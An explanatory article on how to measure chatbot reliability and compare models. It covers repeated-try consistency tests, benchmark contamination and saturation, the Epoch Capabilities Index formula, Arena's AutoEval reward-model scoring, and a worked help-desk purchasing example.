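An arena voter usually sees one attempt at a prompt. If a chatbot fails once in 30 tries, most voters will never notice, but a company that uses it for 3,000 invoices will get about a hundred mistakes.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measures this kind of failure with 544 prompts, grouped into families of four close variants. In one prompt, the chatbot must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colours of certain letters in a neon sign.

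The researchers wrote new questions that people can answer without special knowledge. They kept a question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong in at least one of four attempts and the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Given several chances, all five could solve something in every family, so the problem was mostly reliability.

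If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time, but 16 in a row only 61% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster on certain prompts, so long correct runs are more common than this, but the single-try score still makes a model look more dependable than it is.

These results don't measure the failure rate for easy tasks in general, because the researchers chose questions that models had previously got wrong. The ranking is also less precise than 544 prompts would suggest, because the prompts belong to only 136 families. The leader's score of 92.4% therefore has a margin of error of around 4.5 points. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, which matters little to a company that only handles text.

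Google has an interest in the result, but its own models didn't come first, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

A small organisation can copy the design by taking real requests and changing details that shouldn't affect the difficulty, such as the customer's name, the order of the facts or the amounts. A chatbot that handles a refund of £40 correctly should also handle one of £45.

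### Questions that models have already seen

Close variants also help detect contamination. If a model recalls an answer it has seen, rewording the question should lower its score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) classified 13.8% of MMLU's questions as contaminated. When questions were reworded, the accuracy of six models fell by an average of seven percentage points, and by almost 20 in law and ethics. Some of the drop may have come from rewordings that were less clear than the originals, so people should check that a new version still has the same answer.

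Secret questions offer better protection. Google has published only about 20% of Humanity's First Exam, enough for outsiders to see what the questions are like. But secrecy makes errors harder to find. Outsiders found the faulty physics answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions and the answer key.

Replacing questions regularly is another solution, but scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. The organiser can link the two sets of scores by giving several frozen models both the old and new questions. A company that writes questions from its own records avoids most contamination if its contracts stop suppliers from training on the prompts it sends.

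### How quickly tests fill up

Humanity's Last Exam was designed to stay hard. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, about 8%. On the text-only questions, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) lists o1 at 7.8% and o3-mini at 13.4%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools, 66 points above o1's score about 22 months earlier.

Tools such as web search probably account for some of that gain, so it doesn't measure only what the models know. The remaining room for improvement may also be less than 26 points. If a sixth of all the reference answers were wrong, as in the physics sample, even a model that answered every question correctly could hardly score above 84%. But the sample covered only multi-step physics problems, and the error rate may differ in other subjects.

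The same happened to SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles. Its website still gives a human baseline of 83.7%, from nine people, but the claim that this beats every model tested is now crossed out.

A saturated test is still useful for detecting problems. If a company's chatbot has always answered 99% of basic questions correctly and suddenly gets 93%, something is wrong. Choosing between two good models requires questions hard enough that both sometimes fail.

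### Putting different tests on one scale

Saturation makes it hard to compare models over several years, because old and new models rarely take the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, solves this by linking tests through the models they share. According to Epoch AI, it combines 41 tests. The formula resembles Bradley–Terry, with the test as the opponent:

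$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1. Model P scored 90% on the first and 50% on the second, which makes the second test 22 points harder. Model Q took only the first test and scored 50%. Model R took only the second and scored 73%, which puts it 10 points above that test's difficulty. R is therefore 32 points ahead of Q, although they never took the same test. The real index estimates all these values together from many overlapping results.

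The slope determines which models a test can tell apart. Epoch AI illustrates this with two tests of equal difficulty (145.4), WeirdML, which has unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, which has abstract puzzles:

| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 much better than WeirdML does, but it is nearly useless for models far above or below that level. WeirdML can distinguish models across a wider range, though less sharply.

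Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150 and scores every other model relative to these two, much as Arena scores models relative to Mixtral. Because the two anchor scores are fixed, they have no margin of error. For other models, Epoch gives a 90% interval, which is narrower than Arena's 95% interval would be for the same data.

The links between periods are more reliable than Arena's in one respect, because a question from 2024 is unchanged in 2026. But contamination can make an old test easier for new models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) also point out that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet.

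A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A company buying a coding assistant should look at scores on coding tests and use the index mainly to see roughly which generation a model belongs to.

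### AutoEval scores before the votes arrive

On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a new model's score on the day of release, before enough people have voted. It uses a reward model, an AI model that rates answers by how much people would like them, which Arena trained on millions of its visitors' votes.

Arena calculates an AutoEval score in four steps:

1. It samples real prompts from live battles, together with the answers that visitors saw.
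2. The new model answers the same prompts in place of one of the original models.
3. The reward model rates both answers and turns the difference into a partial vote. Ratings of 1.4 and 1.0, for example, would count as a 60% chance of winning.
4. Arena adds these votes to the human votes on other models and calculates the scores as usual.

All this takes less than an hour. The score carries an "AutoEval" label until enough people have voted.

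To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on votes through April 2026 and used it to score models released later. Its scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the live scores. In comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval identified the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15. Testing on later models makes this much stronger evidence than a correlation with old results would be.

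An AutoEval score can show that a new model belongs near the top, but it still can't show whether the model is third or eighth. In the mid-November top ten, eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were four points or less, and Arena treats models within five points of each other as indistinguishable.

Arena says its text reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than leading general-purpose AI judges. A model that predicts votes accurately should also reproduce voters' mistakes, such as choosing a fluent wrong answer. Agreement between AutoEval and the live ranking is therefore no evidence that either favors factually correct answers.

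The reward model also needs updating as tastes change, and it may misjudge a model that writes in an unfamiliar way. Developers with access to it could tune their models to score well on it. Arena showed how well such tuning can work with images when it trained FLUX.2-dev, an image generator, on a mixture of preference signals and explicit criteria, which moved it to second place in the live ranking.

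### A worked plan for choosing between two models

Suppose a company is choosing between models A and B for its help desk, and A is more expensive. The company wants the model to answer questions about orders and refunds correctly, and to draft customer replies that its staff like.

The company writes down its decision rule, which is that A must be at least four percentage points more accurate than B to justify its price. If staff clearly prefer B, the company will look more closely at the answers, but it won't choose B for that reason alone.

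To build the fixed test, two specialists choose 200 past customer requests with answers they can check, roughly matching how often customers send each kind. They add three variants of each of 50 of these requests for a separate consistency check. Both models answer every request and variant four times under the same instructions.

If the two kinds of luck are as large as Wang found for final models on a maths test, the margin of error on the accuracy gap will be about ±3.5 points. Running the 200 requests only once would give ±5.5 points. Reaching ±3.5 points with single runs would take 500 requests, and checking 300 more answers by hand takes far more work than running a chatbot again.

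Staff cast 600 arena votes on fresh requests, in a tool they already use. About 450 are decisive, which gives a margin of about ±4.6 points on the win rate. The test questions stay out of the arena so that the two results are independent.

On the 200 requests, A is right 82% of the time and B 76%. In the consistency check, A gets all four versions right on every attempt for 36 of the 50 requests, and B for 29. That difference rests on few requests, but the failures are worth reading. In the arena, however, B wins 56% of the decisive votes, which is also more than luck would easily explain.

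**Find out why they disagree.** The specialists mark 100 of the decisive battles without seeing the models' names or the votes:

| Which answers were correct | Battles | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 62 | 37 |
| Only A's | 18 | 6 |
| Only B's | 12 | 9 |
| Neither | 8 | 4 |

B's lead comes from battles in which both answers were correct. When only one was correct, staff chose it 21 times out of 30, so they care about accuracy, but they missed nearly a third of the errors. Judging from the 37 answers, B's drafts seem shorter and friendlier.

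Writing style is easier to fix than accuracy, so the company writes new instructions asking for short, friendly drafts, gives them to both models, and repeats the fixed test and the final comparison with fresh votes. If A keeps its lead in accuracy and staff no longer clearly prefer B, the company should buy A. At 1,000 requests a month, a six-point lead means about 60 more correct answers a month, which the company can weigh against the difference in price.

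### Reading agreement and disagreement

Other combinations of results need different follow-ups. In the table, "no clear difference" means the gap is smaller than its margin of error.

| Fixed test | Votes | Most likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better | A preferred | A is better at the work and people notice | Choose A if the price is acceptable |
| A better | No clear difference | Voters miss A's advantage, or it concerns requests they rarely make | Have specialists mark some battles, and choose A if errors are costly |
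| A better | B preferred | B writes more attractively, or is better at something the test leaves out | Compare the votes when both answers are correct |
| No clear difference | A preferred | The test is too easy or too narrow, or A has the better style | Check whether both scores are near 100%, then add harder or open-ended requests |
| No clear difference | No clear difference | The models are similar, or there is too little data | Check the margins, and choose the cheaper model if they are small enough |

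A model may also do better on a public test because it has seen the questions. If it beats another model on the public test but loses to it on a private test and in the votes, such contamination is the first thing to check. If a model wins votes without doing better on tests, its developer may have trained it on Arena conversations, as Singh and colleagues did in their experiment.

Finding no clear difference does not show that the models are equally accurate. If the gap in accuracy is one point with a margin of ±8, A could still be nine points better. The company in the example needs an advantage of at least four points, and it can rule out an advantage that large only if the whole interval lies below four, as it would with a gap of one point and a margin of ±2.

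After the purchase, the company can keep running the fixed test every month on the chosen model and one or two frozen reference models. If all the scores fall, the cause is probably the test set-up or the AI judge.
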